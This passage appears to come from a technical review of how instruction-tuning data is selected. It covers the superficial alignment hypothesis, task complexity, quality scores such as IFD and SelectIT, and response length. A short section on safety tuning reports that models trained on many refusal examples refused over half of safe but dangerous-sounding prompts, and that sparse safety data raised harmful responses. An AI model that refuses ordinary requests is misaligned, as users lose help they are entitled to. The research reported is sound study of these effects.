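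| Test | LIMA-1k accuracy | Task-1k accuracy | Judge preferred LIMA-1k | Judge preferred Task-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On GSM8K, the judge almost never preferred Task-1k, even though it was right three times as often as the model trained on LIMA's data. Task-1k had learned to write terse steps, while models trained on LIMA's data learn a fuller, friendlier style. The same judge favoured the more accurate model on SubQA, so model judges don't always fail this way. But a high win rate for LIMA's data is very weak evidence that the resulting model can do maths.

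Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error to see what the extra examples taught. Formatting improved quickly and levelled off after about 100 examples, while errors of reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the training set grew. So the models learned format from a few examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but they went on to learn something else. The researchers allow that fine-tuning might teach a model to make better use of reasoning it already had, rather than give it a new ability, and counting errors can't distinguish between the two.

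The team also tested whether fine-tuning can add facts. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends, and trained the model on a direct question and answer for each. They then asked questions that needed one further step, such as who is the father of the artist with Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. The base model's correct answers rose from 12 to 37 out of 100. A version already trained on two-step questions rose from 27 to 55. So knowledge doesn't come entirely from pretraining, but Zhou and colleagues had only said "almost" entirely, and a hundred facts is a tiny amount compared with what a model learns in pretraining.

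### Superficial knowledge and refusals

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers $h$, and its final layer, a matrix $W$, converts $h$ into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze the base versions of Llama-2 and added an adjustable matrix to this layer alone:

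$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

They trained $\Delta W$ to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of the official assistant, Llama-2-chat. Since $h$ stays the same for any given text, training changes how the model picks the next token but not how it processes the text. They call whatever a model can gain this way superficial knowledge.

On a set of harmful requests, the new layer cut the rate of harmful responses from 66% to zero in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 80% to zero in the 13-billion-parameter model, matching the official assistants. On other tests it recovered only part of the improvement, on average 58% on GSM8K and 78% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are truthful and informative.

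In one maths problem, Toula buys three dozen donuts at \$68 a dozen, two dozen mini cupcakes at \$80 and six dozen mini cheesecakes at \$55. The base model added the three prices and ignored the quantities. With the new layer, it worked step by step and got the correct subtotals of \$204, \$160 and \$330, but gave the total as \$894. The official assistant gave the correct total, \$694. The error was a single digit, which would have little effect on a token count like Lin and colleagues'.

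The definition is debatable, however. The final layer of the 7-billion-parameter model has about 131 million weights, so changing only that layer is restricted but not tiny. If adjusting that layer doesn't bring out an ability, some other small change still might.

Refusals seem to fit the hypothesis best. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) measured how many examples a model needs to learn them by adding between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, mostly harmful requests with refusals, to 20,000 examples from Alpaca. LLaMA 7B tuned without safety examples responded unsafely to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially without a measurable loss on general benchmarks. With 2,000, the model became overcautious on more than half of 50 safe prompts that sounded dangerous, such as "Where can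 I shoot a photo?"

A few hundred examples were enough, but their wording mattered. Bianchi and colleagues used two versions of each harmful request, a question ("How do I break into a house?") and an instruction to write a guide to doing so. Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instructions. Apparently, the models had learned to refuse based on a request's phrasing as well as its content.

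The position of a refusal can matter too. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) reports that phrases like "I cannot" consistently come within the first few tokens of responses in safety data, and that models trained on such data struggle to refuse once they have started a harmful answer. A dataset can also have too few safety examples. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Llama-2 models fine-tuned on LIMA's data, which includes 13 safety examples, responded harmfully more often than the base models did. At 7 billion parameters, the fine-tuned model responded harmfully to 84% of the harmful requests and the base model to 66%. At 13 billion, the rates were 82% and 80%.

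### Task complexity

These studies use different meanings of "superficial", which makes it hard to say whether they disagree. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a single measure. Take a task $T$, which consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs, and a target score $\delta$. Let $\theta$ be the weights of a model, which a program $P$ may use for free. The complexity of reaching the target with that model's help is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that does it:

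$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of grade-school maths problems without a pretrained model would need to contain everything required to understand English, plan a solution and carry it out. If the program can call a good model, it might need little more than a prompt. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks are very complex without a pretrained model and much simpler with one.

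This definition brings together three arguments for the hypothesis that had seemed unrelated: that a few training examples are enough, that changing a few parameters is enough, and that a good prompt is enough. Each corresponds to a kind of short program. The first contains some training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering questions. The second contains an adapter, a small set of extra weights to attach to the model, and the third contains a prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compressed the examples and prompts using the model's predictions, so that text to which the model assigns a higher probability takes fewer bits. They didn't count the code of standard Python libraries toward the program's length.

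Some of the programs they found were very short. The pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help, and a program of 4,358 bits raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. That program is 545 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph of plain text. This is too little to teach arithmetic from scratch, so the model must have had most of the ability already. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, training examples at medium lengths and adapters at the longest.

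They also compared models before and after post-training, the stage that includes SFT. For the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K rose with program length up to about 6 gigabytes, then levelled off at 58.4%. The post-trained version reached 82.8%, and making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect. On this measure, post-training mostly makes abilities easier to reach. The post-training data included the GSM8K training set, which may explain part of the change, so the team ran further comparisons on two other tasks.

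The framework suggests a reply to Raghavendra and colleagues. If the target score is part of the definition, a task can be simple at one score and complex at a higher one. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, so the last six points took about 275 times as much information as reaching 72.2%. In such a case, we would expect steady improvement with more data, which is consistent with a small amount of data producing a large gain.

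Vergara-Browne and colleagues also dispute Chen and colleagues' definition. When they retrained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were long and scored poorly, and other methods did much better with fewer bits. They see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a change to the last layer can bring out. This seems right, so the missing 42% of the GSM8K gain doesn't show that the base model lacked the ability.

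Both replies have drawbacks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial. The hypothesis becomes clearer but much harder to refute, because almost any result is compatible with some choice of program length and score.

The estimates are also only upper bounds. A working program shows that the complexity is no greater than its length, but a shorter one may exist, and no general procedure can find the shortest. The 545-byte result is therefore solid evidence that little information is needed, while the 6-gigabyte figure is weak evidence that a lot is needed. The team also could not estimate the complexity of these tasks without a model, so that half of the claim remains an assumption, though a very plausible one.

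### What the hypothesis implies for selection

For someone choosing data, the most important detail is that a program's length doesn't include the search that produced it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many settings and kept the best results. The existence of a short program that works doesn't mean that any short program will. Similarly, the superficial alignment hypothesis implies that a few examples can be enough, but it doesn't imply which ones.

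The hypothesis suggests a prediction, though this is an inference and not something Zhou and colleagues argued. If fine-tuning teaches only format, a model should learn much the same thing from any example in the right format. Different random subsets of a pool with a consistent style should then work about equally well, and careful selection within that pool should help little.

Experiments with prompts mostly support this. When Lin and colleagues replaced URIAL's three examples with three others they had also curated, Mistral-7B's average score went from 4.63 to 4.64, though they tried only one replacement set. Zhao and colleagues drew three examples at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 carefully generated instructions and answers, and repeated the draw five times. These examples matched URIAL's hand-written ones on Mistral-7B-v0.2 and beat them on Llama-3.1-8B. Three random examples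 from Evol-Instruct, a lower-quality pool, did worse than URIAL's, so the choice of pool mattered more than hand-picking the examples.

They also mismatched the questions and answers in URIAL's examples to see what the model was using. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.99 on first questions with the correct pairs, and 6.24 when each question was paired with the answer to a different question of the same type. The score fell to 4.13 when the answers came from another type of task, so that their style was wrong too. The right style mattered more than the right content, but content also affected the score.

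Searching for good examples helped on the test that guided the search. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 SkillMix examples as a fourth addition to URIAL's prompt and kept the one that produced the best MT-Bench score. Llama-3.1-8B's score on first questions rose from 6.95 to 7.61. On AlpacaEval, which hadn't guided the choice, adding the best example raised Llama's win rate from 7.3% to 8.6% but lowered Mistral's from 8.2% to 7.5%. Some of the improvement was probably specific to MT-Bench.

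These results come from prompting, and fine-tuning may behave differently. *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a consistent style matters in fine-tuning by keeping the prompts fixed and changing who wrote the responses. The prompts were 407 from LIMA and 944 coding questions from Stack Exchange. Chat models either rewrote the human answers, keeping the meaning, or answered from scratch. The "correctness" columns show GPT-4's ratings of a sample of the training responses. The win rate is against GPT-4, as judged by a Llama model.

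| Author of the responses | Correctness, LIMA prompts | Win rate after training | Correctness, coding | Coding problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.14 | 1.9% | 3.70 | 26.6% |
| GPT-3.5, rewriting the human answers | 4.00 | 3.6% | 3.70 | 29.8% |
| GPT-3.5, from scratch | 4.16 | 5.7% | 3.45 | 31.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat, from scratch | 3.48 | 6.2% | 1.70 | 26.4% |

Training on the human answers, which varied most in style, gave the worst results on LIMA's prompts. Even the smallest chat model's less accurate answers produced a higher win rate. A model judge may favor model-written text, but GPT-3.5's answers also did better than the human ones on coding, where programs checked the results. The smallest model's answers lost their advantage on coding because they were so often wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that consistency helps when quality is similar but can't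 make up for a large drop in quality. Their experiment doesn't fully isolate consistency, because having one model write every answer also changes the style itself.

The prediction fails when subsets come from pools that teach different things. LIMA-1k and Task-1k had the same number of examples and both were clean, yet models trained on them scored 32 points apart on GSM8K. Bianchi and colleagues' models behaved differently depending on whether the same harmful requests were phrased as questions or instructions. A random sample can't contain what its pool lacks, so a random subset of a pool with no maths in it won't bring out a model's maths ability.

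Even within a suitable pool, the power law leaves some room for selection to help, since a model that is still learning from more examples might learn more from better ones. The fitted curves give a rough idea of how much. If 1,000 selected examples were as useful as 2,000 random ones, Llama-3-8B's GSM8K score would rise from about 48% to 52.5%, a worthwhile gain, but its coding score would rise by only about one point. Xia and colleagues' random draws differed by almost seven points on HumanEval, so a single comparison of coding scores could easily miss a method that had doubled the value of the data.

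## Selection by the quality score of each example

Most early selection methods scored every example, sorted the pool and kept the top $k$, on the assumption that some examples teach a model more than others. They differed mainly in where the score came from. Some had a stronger model grade each example. Others measured how well a model predicts the response, or had a model rate the example and checked how confident it was in the rating. Papers from 2023 and 2024 reported that training on 5% to 20% of a pool, chosen this way, could beat training on the whole pool. Xia and colleagues later tried several of these scores on much larger pools and found that they rarely beat random sampling.

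### A stronger model as grader

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, had ChatGPT grade all 52,002 examples in Alpaca. The prompt contained the instruction, any accompanying input and the response. It asked for a rating of the response's accuracy from 0 to 5, followed by an explanation. The team kept every example that scored at least 4.5, which left 9,229, or about 18% of the pool. (A threshold is a top-$k$ rule in which the grades determine $k$.)

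They then fine-tuned LLaMA on these examples with Alpaca's training settings. GPT-4 compared the resulting model, AlpaGasus, with one trained on the full pool and judged AlpaGasus better on all four sets of test prompts, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. Three people also compared the larger versions on 160 prompts. By majority vote, AlpaGasus won 63 times, lost 33 times and tied 64 times.

The study did include a random baseline of the same size, and GPT-4 clearly preferred AlpaGasus to this model too. On benchmarks, the differences were much smaller (DROP has questions that require reasoning about a paragraph):

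| Benchmark | 7B, random | 7B, selected | 7B, full pool | 13B, random | 13B, selected | 13B, full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 31.9 | 33.8 | 33.0 | 38.6 | 38.9 | 38.7 |
| DROP | 25.9 | 26.0 | 25.9 | 33.4 | 34.4 | 33.8 |
| HumanEval | 11.6 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 15.2 | 15.9 | 15.7 |
| MMLU | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.9 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 47.9 |

The selected examples beat the random ones in all eight comparisons, but the random scores seem to come from a single draw, and some of the gaps are tiny. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the gain is about one extra problem solved at each size.

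The grades were also coarse. When Chen and colleagues lowered the threshold to 4.0, 39,000 examples qualified. ChatGPT graded in half-point steps, so about 30,000 examples, well over half the pool, must have scored exactly 4.0. Someone selecting 20,000 examples by grade would take the 9,229 that scored above 4.0, then have no basis in the grades for choosing the rest from the 30,000 that tied.

A perfect score is weak evidence that an example will teach a model much. One example that scored 5.0 translates "Bonne chance" as "Good luck", and another completes the proverb that begins "An apple a day". A base model probably knows both already. A full paragraph comparing commercial and investment banks was removed because ChatGPT gave it 4.0, marking it down for lack of detail. The scores look more useful at the bottom of the scale, where a request for a company logo with no response and a muddled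 classification of a banana both got 2.0. Removing examples like these is surely a good idea, but the threshold removed 82% of the pool, and most of the removed examples had scored 4.0.

The filter also removed coding examples at a higher rate than the rest of the data. Of 718 examples that mention a common programming language, it kept 85 (12%). In one test set, AlpaGasus matched or beat the full-pool model on 22 of 29 skills but did worse on the other seven, including coding. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker coding to the loss of coding examples and conclude that the data should stay balanced across categories, which scoring each example separately can't ensure.

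Other graders have their own problems. In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) had three models grade 300,000 examples from five datasets, including Alpaca, in whole points from 0 to 5. Grades from the two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, bunched heavily at 3, while those from GPT-4o-mini were more spread out. Some grades were wrong. When asked which part of Donald Trump a gunshot injured in 2024, one response denied that anyone had shot him, and GPT-4 gave it a 5 while a human gave it a 1. Rewording the grading prompt would not have helped if the grader's training data ended before the shooting.

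Pang and colleagues estimated how common such errors are without knowing the right grades. They assumed that examples with similar embeddings deserve the same grade. If one example has a 5 and its two nearest neighbours both have a 2, something has probably gone wrong. From the frequency of such patterns across the pool, they estimated the probability of each mistake,

$$T_{ij} = P(\text{grade given} = j \mid \text{true grade} = i)$$

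Most of GPT-4o-mini's estimated errors were between adjacent grades, while the smaller models made more errors, and their errors were more varied. The assumption that examples with similar embeddings deserve the same grade is doubtful for factual answers, since a right answer and a wrong one can differ by a single word and have almost the same embedding. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that averaging over the whole pool reduces the effect of such cases and that their grades reflect more than correctness.

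### The model's own loss

Another family of scores needs no grader and uses a model's loss on the response, measured before fine-tuning or shortly after it begins. The average loss per response token is written $s(A \mid Q)$ for a response $A$ to a prompt $Q$, and perplexity is $e^{s(A \mid Q)}$. An average loss of 1.2 gives a perplexity of 3.3, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 3.3 equally likely tokens.

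It isn't obvious whether to prefer examples with high or low loss or perplexity. A model may have the most to learn from responses it predicts badly, but it also predicts typos, wrong answers and unusual names badly. The evidence is mostly against choosing high values. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, trained LLaMA on the Alpaca examples with the highest average loss, and the result was far worse than the official Alpaca model. Harada and colleagues compared whole datasets and found that lower perplexity under the base model went with better results on many tasks after fine-tuning, but this doesn't tell us which examples to pick within a dataset.

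The cross-entropy rule that Xia and colleagues tested adds up the loss over all the tokens and keeps the examples with the highest totals, so it tends to select long responses to simple instructions. A 500-token response with an average loss of 0.5 scores 250, while a 50-token response with an average loss of 2.0 scores only 100. Averaging the loss over the tokens removes this effect but can favor short responses instead, because short texts tend to have high perplexity.

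### Instruction-Following Difficulty

Li and colleagues had a more interesting objection to raw loss. A response can be hard to predict because the text itself is unusual, or because the model doesn't see how it follows from the instruction, and they wanted to isolate the second reason. They therefore measured the loss with and without the instruction and took the ratio, which they called Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD):

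$$\mathrm{IFD}(Q, A) = \frac{s(A \mid Q)}{s(A)}$$

Suppose a response has an average loss of 2.0 on its own and 1.2 after the instruction. Its IFD is 1.2/2.0 = 0.6, so the instruction removed 40% of the loss. A value near 1 means the instruction barely helped to predict the response. A value above 1 means the instruction made the response harder to predict, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the two don't match. They discard those examples and keep the highest-scoring ones among the rest.

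The top-ranked examples therefore score only slightly lower than the rejected ones, since an IFD of 0.99 puts an example near the top and 1.01 disqualifies it. A nearly irrelevant response can score just below 1, and so can a good response to an open-ended request. The second case seems to be common. Among the top 5% of Alpaca examples (about 2,600), 261 were requests to write, generate or create a story. The bottom 5% included many requests to rewrite or edit a sentence, where the prompt already contains most of the answer. Li and colleagues think high scores identify tasks that need creativity and deep understanding. A simpler explanation is that a prompt like "write a story" gives the model very little help in predicting the words of the response.

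A base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so the team first trained LLaMA-7B for one epoch on 1,000 examples, ten from each of 100 clusters of similar instructions. They used this model to compute the scores, then trained the original base model on the top-scoring examples. The model trained on the top 5% of Alpaca won 49 of 100 human comparisons with the official Alpaca model and lost 26. Models trained on random subsets of 5%, 10% and 15% did worse than the official model, and those trained on the examples with the lowest IFD scores did worst.

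The gains were smaller on WizardLM, a set of 70,000 examples made with the Evol-Instruct method. A model trained on the top 10% won 37 human comparisons with the full-pool model and lost 31, a difference that could easily be chance. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 61.4%, compared with 62.0% for the full pool. MMLU scores fell on both datasets, from 41.7 to 36.5 with Alpaca and from 37.8 to 33.1 with WizardLM. At least on Alpaca, people preferred the model trained on examples selected for IFD, but it answered fewer knowledge questions correctly.

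IFD also favours very short instructions. When Xia and colleagues applied it to OpenHermes, the selected instructions averaged 42 tokens. They attribute this to the effect of length on perplexity. The ratio itself may also contribute, because a short instruction carries less information that could lower the loss. A detailed request makes the answer easier to predict, so it gets a lower IFD. This is odd for a quality score, since a clear and specific instruction would normally count in an example's favour.

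### Cheaper scores from smaller models

Computing IFD for all of Alpaca took 161 minutes with LLaMA2-7B. A follow-up paper, *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), reduced this to 8 minutes by using GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It also skipped the preliminary training. The paper examined whether such a weak model would rank the examples similarly to the larger one.

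IFD scores from GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B put the whole pool in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.68 on Alpaca and 0.80 on WizardLM, where 1 means an identical order. But selection depends on the top of the ranking, where the two rankings matched much less closely. Only 28% of the examples in LLaMA2-7B's top 5% on Alpaca were also in GPT-2's top 5%. That is far more than the 5% expected by chance, but most of the chosen examples were still different.

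The team fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on 5% subsets of Alpaca, each chosen by a different method, and GPT-4 compared each model with one trained on all of Alpaca. The winning score below is wins minus losses, divided by the number of prompts, plus 1, so a score of 1 means wins and losses were equal.

| How the 5% was chosen | Winning score |
|---|---|
| Highest IFD, computed by LLaMA2-7B | 1.303 |
| Highest IFD, computed by GPT-2 | 1.133 |
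| At random | 0.936 |
| For diversity alone, using clusters | 0.927 |
| By GPT-2's perplexity | 0.261 |

Training on the examples selected with GPT-2 worked better than training on the full pool or the random subset, and selecting with LLaMA2-7B worked better still. Selection by perplexity performed very badly. GPT-2 selection's advantage over the full pool nearly disappeared with better data. On Alpaca-GPT4, which has the same instructions with responses from GPT-4, the model trained on the top 5% selected with GPT-2 won 49 of 100 human comparisons against the full-pool model and lost 46. On the original Alpaca, the equivalent model won 50 and lost 32. As with the filters on LIMA's forum data, a quality score seems to help most when there is a lot of bad data to remove.

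*Superfiltering* also changed the definition of IFD by dividing perplexities instead of losses. This ranks examples by the difference between the two losses, which can reverse their order. The example with losses of 1.2 and 2.0 has a loss ratio of 0.6 and a perplexity ratio of 0.45. Another example, with losses of 0.3 and 0.6, has a loss ratio of 0.5 and a perplexity ratio of 0.74. The first is harder by the original definition, and the second is harder by the new one. Both versions are called IFD, which is still in use. *T-SHIRT* (2025) builds on it as a well-established measure of quality, and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses the perplexity version.

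Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, measured difficulty by how slowly a model learns an example. If $P_i$ is the perplexity of the response after epoch $i$ and training lasts $n$ epochs, the score is the share of the total improvement that comes in the first epoch:

$$\mathrm{LP}(1) = \frac{P_0 - P_1}{P_0 - P_n}$$

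A low value means that most of the learning comes later, so the example is hard. The team selected the hardest examples within each cluster, which also preserved some diversity. They compared different parts of the ranking, which is a better test than looking only at the top. When GPT-3.5 judged the outputs, models trained on the hardest third of Alpaca or Dolly beat models trained on the full pool. The easiest third did worse than a random third.

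These rankings carried over between model sizes to some extent. The reported correlation of 0.52 between the rankings from a 350-million-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model implies that they put about 76% of pairs of Alpaca examples in the same order, compared with 50% for random rankings. The larger model performed better when trained on 10% of Alpaca selected by the smaller model than when trained on the full pool.

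### A rating weighted by confidence

SelectIT, by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SelectIT*, goes back to asking for a rating but avoids the ties that come with whole or half points. A base model receives an example and a request to rate it from 1 to 5. Instead of taking only the most likely rating, the method looks at the probability $P_i$ of each of the five digits, scaled so that they sum to 1. If $b$ is the most likely rating, the score is

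$$S = b \times \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{5} |P_i - P_b| = b \times \frac{5P_b - 1}{4}$$

The multiplier is 1 when the model is certain and 0 when all five ratings are equally likely. A rating of 5 with a probability of 0.5 scores 1.9, while a 3 with a probability of 0.9 scores 2.6. The score therefore favours examples that are easy to rate, even if the rating is mediocre.

The method repeats this with five differently worded requests, then divides the mean score by $1 + 0.2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across the five. This lowers the score of examples whose rating depends on the wording. Finally, it averages the results from several models, weighting each model by its number of parameters. Liu and colleagues used the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, so the largest had 78% of the weight.

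They kept the top fifth of Alpaca-GPT4, about 10,400 examples, and compared it with other ways of choosing a fifth. These are average scores over six tests, including GSM8K, MMLU and AlpacaEval:

| Training data | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 34.1 | 44.2 |
| Random fifth of the pool | 34.1 | 45.1 |
| Random fifth, drawn from the examples SelectIT rejected | 34.6 | 44.3 |
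| Fifth chosen by length | 35.5 | 47.1 |
| Fifth chosen by SelectIT | 36.2 | 47.1 |

SelectIT beat the random fifth of the pool by about two points at both model sizes. The noise in these scores is probably smaller than that but not negligible. At 7 billion parameters, training on the rejected examples gave a slightly better score than training on a random draw from the whole pool, and the paper's main results give the 13-billion-parameter model's average with the full pool as 44.7 instead of 44.2.

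The length result raises more doubt about SelectIT, because choosing examples by length alone did equally well on the larger model and nearly as well on the smaller one, with almost no computation. Liu and colleagues found that SelectIT tends to rank long examples and ones that involve calculation higher. Some of its advantage may come from this tendency and not from measuring quality more finely.

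The parts of the method also often select different examples. The confidence-weighted rating alone would have selected only 18% of the examples in the final subset, while the version that used five wordings would have selected 64%. If the confidence-weighted rating also selected a fifth of the pool, a random selection of the same size would have included 20% of the final subset on average.

### Different meanings of quality

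These methods all claim to find high-quality data, but their scores measure very different things:

| Score | What earns a high score | Known bias |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's accuracy grade | A response with no apparent errors | Gives most examples the same grade; keeps little code |
| Total cross-entropy | A response that is hard to predict in total | Long responses |
| IFD | An instruction that barely helps to predict the response | Short, open-ended instructions |
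| SelectIT | A high rating given with confidence | Long examples and calculations |

An example can even score high on one measure and low on another. ChatGPT gave "Good luck" full marks as a translation of "Bonne chance" because it is perfect, but its IFD is probably very low because the instruction almost determines the answer. A short story, by contrast, has a high IFD but contains little that a grader could check for accuracy.

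None of these scores prevents near-duplicates from all ranking near the top. Top-scoring examples that aren't near-duplicates can also cluster, as the story requests did under IFD. When Li and colleagues mapped Alpaca's instructions by embedding, high and low scorers fell into clearly separate regions. They took this as evidence that selected data needn't cover every kind of instruction. That may be fine for a general set like Alpaca, but in a pool with one large, high-scoring source, examples from that source could use up most of the budget.

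Two studies from 2026 tested how well such scores predict the value of training data. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) collected 8 to 14 public datasets for each of six domains, such as maths, medicine and law. They fine-tuned base models on each dataset and checked whether the dataset's average score predicted the results. The scores included perplexity, the *Superfiltering* score, and ratings from reward models (models trained to predict human preferences) and several trained graders. Existing scores either worked in only a few domains or were inconsistent, with a higher score predicting better results in one setting and worse results in another. Finance and law were difficult for every score.

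The most reliable predictor was the team's own measure, which compares a dataset's embeddings with those of a good dataset from the same domain. Its correlation with performance exceeded 0.70 in maths, science and medicine. But the design favoured this measure, because each collection deliberately mixed relevant datasets with irrelevant ones. The samples were also small, and with eight datasets a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant. The study is good evidence against a universal quality score, but weaker evidence against using a score to filter a single pool, because a score that can't rank whole datasets might still rank the examples within one.

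In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) compared examples within datasets using four simpler scores: total length, the ratio of response length to prompt length, the rarity of the words in the response, and the similarity between the embeddings of prompt and response. They sorted samples of Super-NaturalInstructions and FLAN by each score, divided them into thirds with equal numbers of tokens, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on each third. The length ratio was the most consistent predictor of low perplexity on held-out examples. Judges' grades of the models' answers overlapped too much to separate the thirds clearly.

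Their most useful finding is that selecting by similarity apparently worked in large part because it also selected examples with a high length ratio, and that the position of those examples in the similarity ranking differed between datasets. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the most similar third gave good results, but on FLAN the middle third did best. Examples with a high length ratio were concentrated in those same thirds. When the team removed these examples from FLAN and sorted the rest by similarity again, the middle third lost its advantage. Removing the high-similarity examples, however, hardly affected the results for the length ratio.

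The experiment used one run per setting, and the length ratio is confounded with the number of response tokens. When total tokens are equal, the third of the data with the highest ratio has the most response tokens, which provide most of the training signal. That third may therefore have done well because it provided more training signal, not because its examples were better. Necula and colleagues didn't test IFD, model grades or SelectIT, but similar confounding could explain why SelectIT did no better than a simple length-based rule on a model with 13 billion parameters.

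## Response length as a selection rule and a confounder

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao and colleagues made length the whole selection method: sort a pool by response length and keep the 1,000 longest. This costs almost nothing and needs no model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca, then had GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 compare its answers to 1,030 prompts with those of three other models. One of these was trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had graded highest, a smaller version of AlpaGasus. The model trained on the longest responses won most of the comparisons that weren't ties:

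| Opponent's training data | Average training response (tokens) | Average answer when tested (tokens) | Win / tie / loss for longest 1,000, GPT-4 as judge (%) | The same, PaLM-2 as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 531 | 212 | 46 / 25 / 28 | 47 / 27 / 26 |
| Top-graded 1,000 from Alpaca | 64 | 100 | 68 / 17 / 16 | 72 / 21 / 7 |
| All of Alpaca | 51 | 86 | 72 / 12 / 15 | 78 / 15 / 7 |

The longest responses averaged 257 tokens, and the model trained on them wrote answers averaging 225 tokens. ChatGPT had graded most of these examples only 3.5, so selecting by length and selecting by grade produced almost entirely different datasets. The win over LIMA didn't hold for every base model. With Llama-2-13B, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on LIMA's data by 44% to 36%.

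Zhao and colleagues also compared models trained on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses against models trained on a random 1,000 from the same pool, using PaLM-2 as the judge. When the pool was Alpaca, the models trained on the longest responses won 72% of comparisons and lost 10%. With OpenHermes, they won 84% and lost 5%. With WizardLM, where responses already average 265 tokens, they won only 40% and lost 31%.

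These gaps look much smaller on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores each answer on its own. There, the two OpenHermes models scored 4.18 and 4.06 out of ten, and the other pairs differed by less than 0.25. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so it could miss a real difference. But if a judge strongly prefers one model in direct comparisons and the two score almost the same separately, the preference may reflect something other than overall quality.

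Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the same rule independently on Llama-2-7B. GPT-4 compared models trained on selected subsets with models trained on random subsets of the same size. The table gives winning scores, where 1 means equal numbers of wins and losses:

| Pool and subset size | Longest responses | ChatGPT's grades | Diversity, using clusters |
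|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | 1.46 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Alpaca, 9,000 | 1.36 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| WizardLM, 4,200 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| Dolly, 1,000 | 1.28 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| Dolly, 3,000 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.98 |

Selecting the longest responses ranked first in all five settings and was the only rule that beat random sampling in every one. Models trained on the shortest responses had winning scores of only about 0.2 against models trained on the full pool.

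### Rewriting and factual benchmarks

Long responses aren't necessarily well written, so Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 criticise each of the 1,000 responses and write a better version with the same content. GPT-3.5 could adjust the level of detail or add bullet points. Fine-tuning on the rewritten responses raised the model's win rate against LIMA from 46% to 61%, and its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 3.2% to 6.0%.

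Length can't explain this improvement. The rewritten training responses were slightly shorter on average (244 tokens instead of 257), and so were the model's answers on AlpacaEval. Something else about the responses, probably their style and structure, had a large effect on the judge's verdicts.

On benchmarks with fixed answers, choosing the longest responses made little difference. These are average scores over four tests, including MMLU and TruthfulQA:

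| Training data for Llama-2-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 53.1 |
| All of Alpaca | 53.3 |
| Longest 1,000 from Alpaca | 54.1 |
| Top-graded 1,000 from Alpaca | 54.4 |
| LIMA | 55.9 |
| Longest 1,000, rewritten | 56.4 |

The longest 1,000 examples did no better than the top-graded 1,000, even though they had beaten them by a wide margin in the judged comparisons. More than half of the improvement from rewriting came from TruthfulQA alone.

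Selecting by length did better on Shen's benchmarks. Over seven tests, the model trained on Alpaca's longest responses averaged 49.9, compared with 47.9 for a random subset and 48.1 for a subset chosen by ChatGPT's grades. The largest gap between the longest and random subsets was on BBH, where they scored 41.3 and 35.2. The base model scored 39.6, so most of that gap came from the random subset making the model worse, and that subset may have been an unlucky draw.

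### Three explanations

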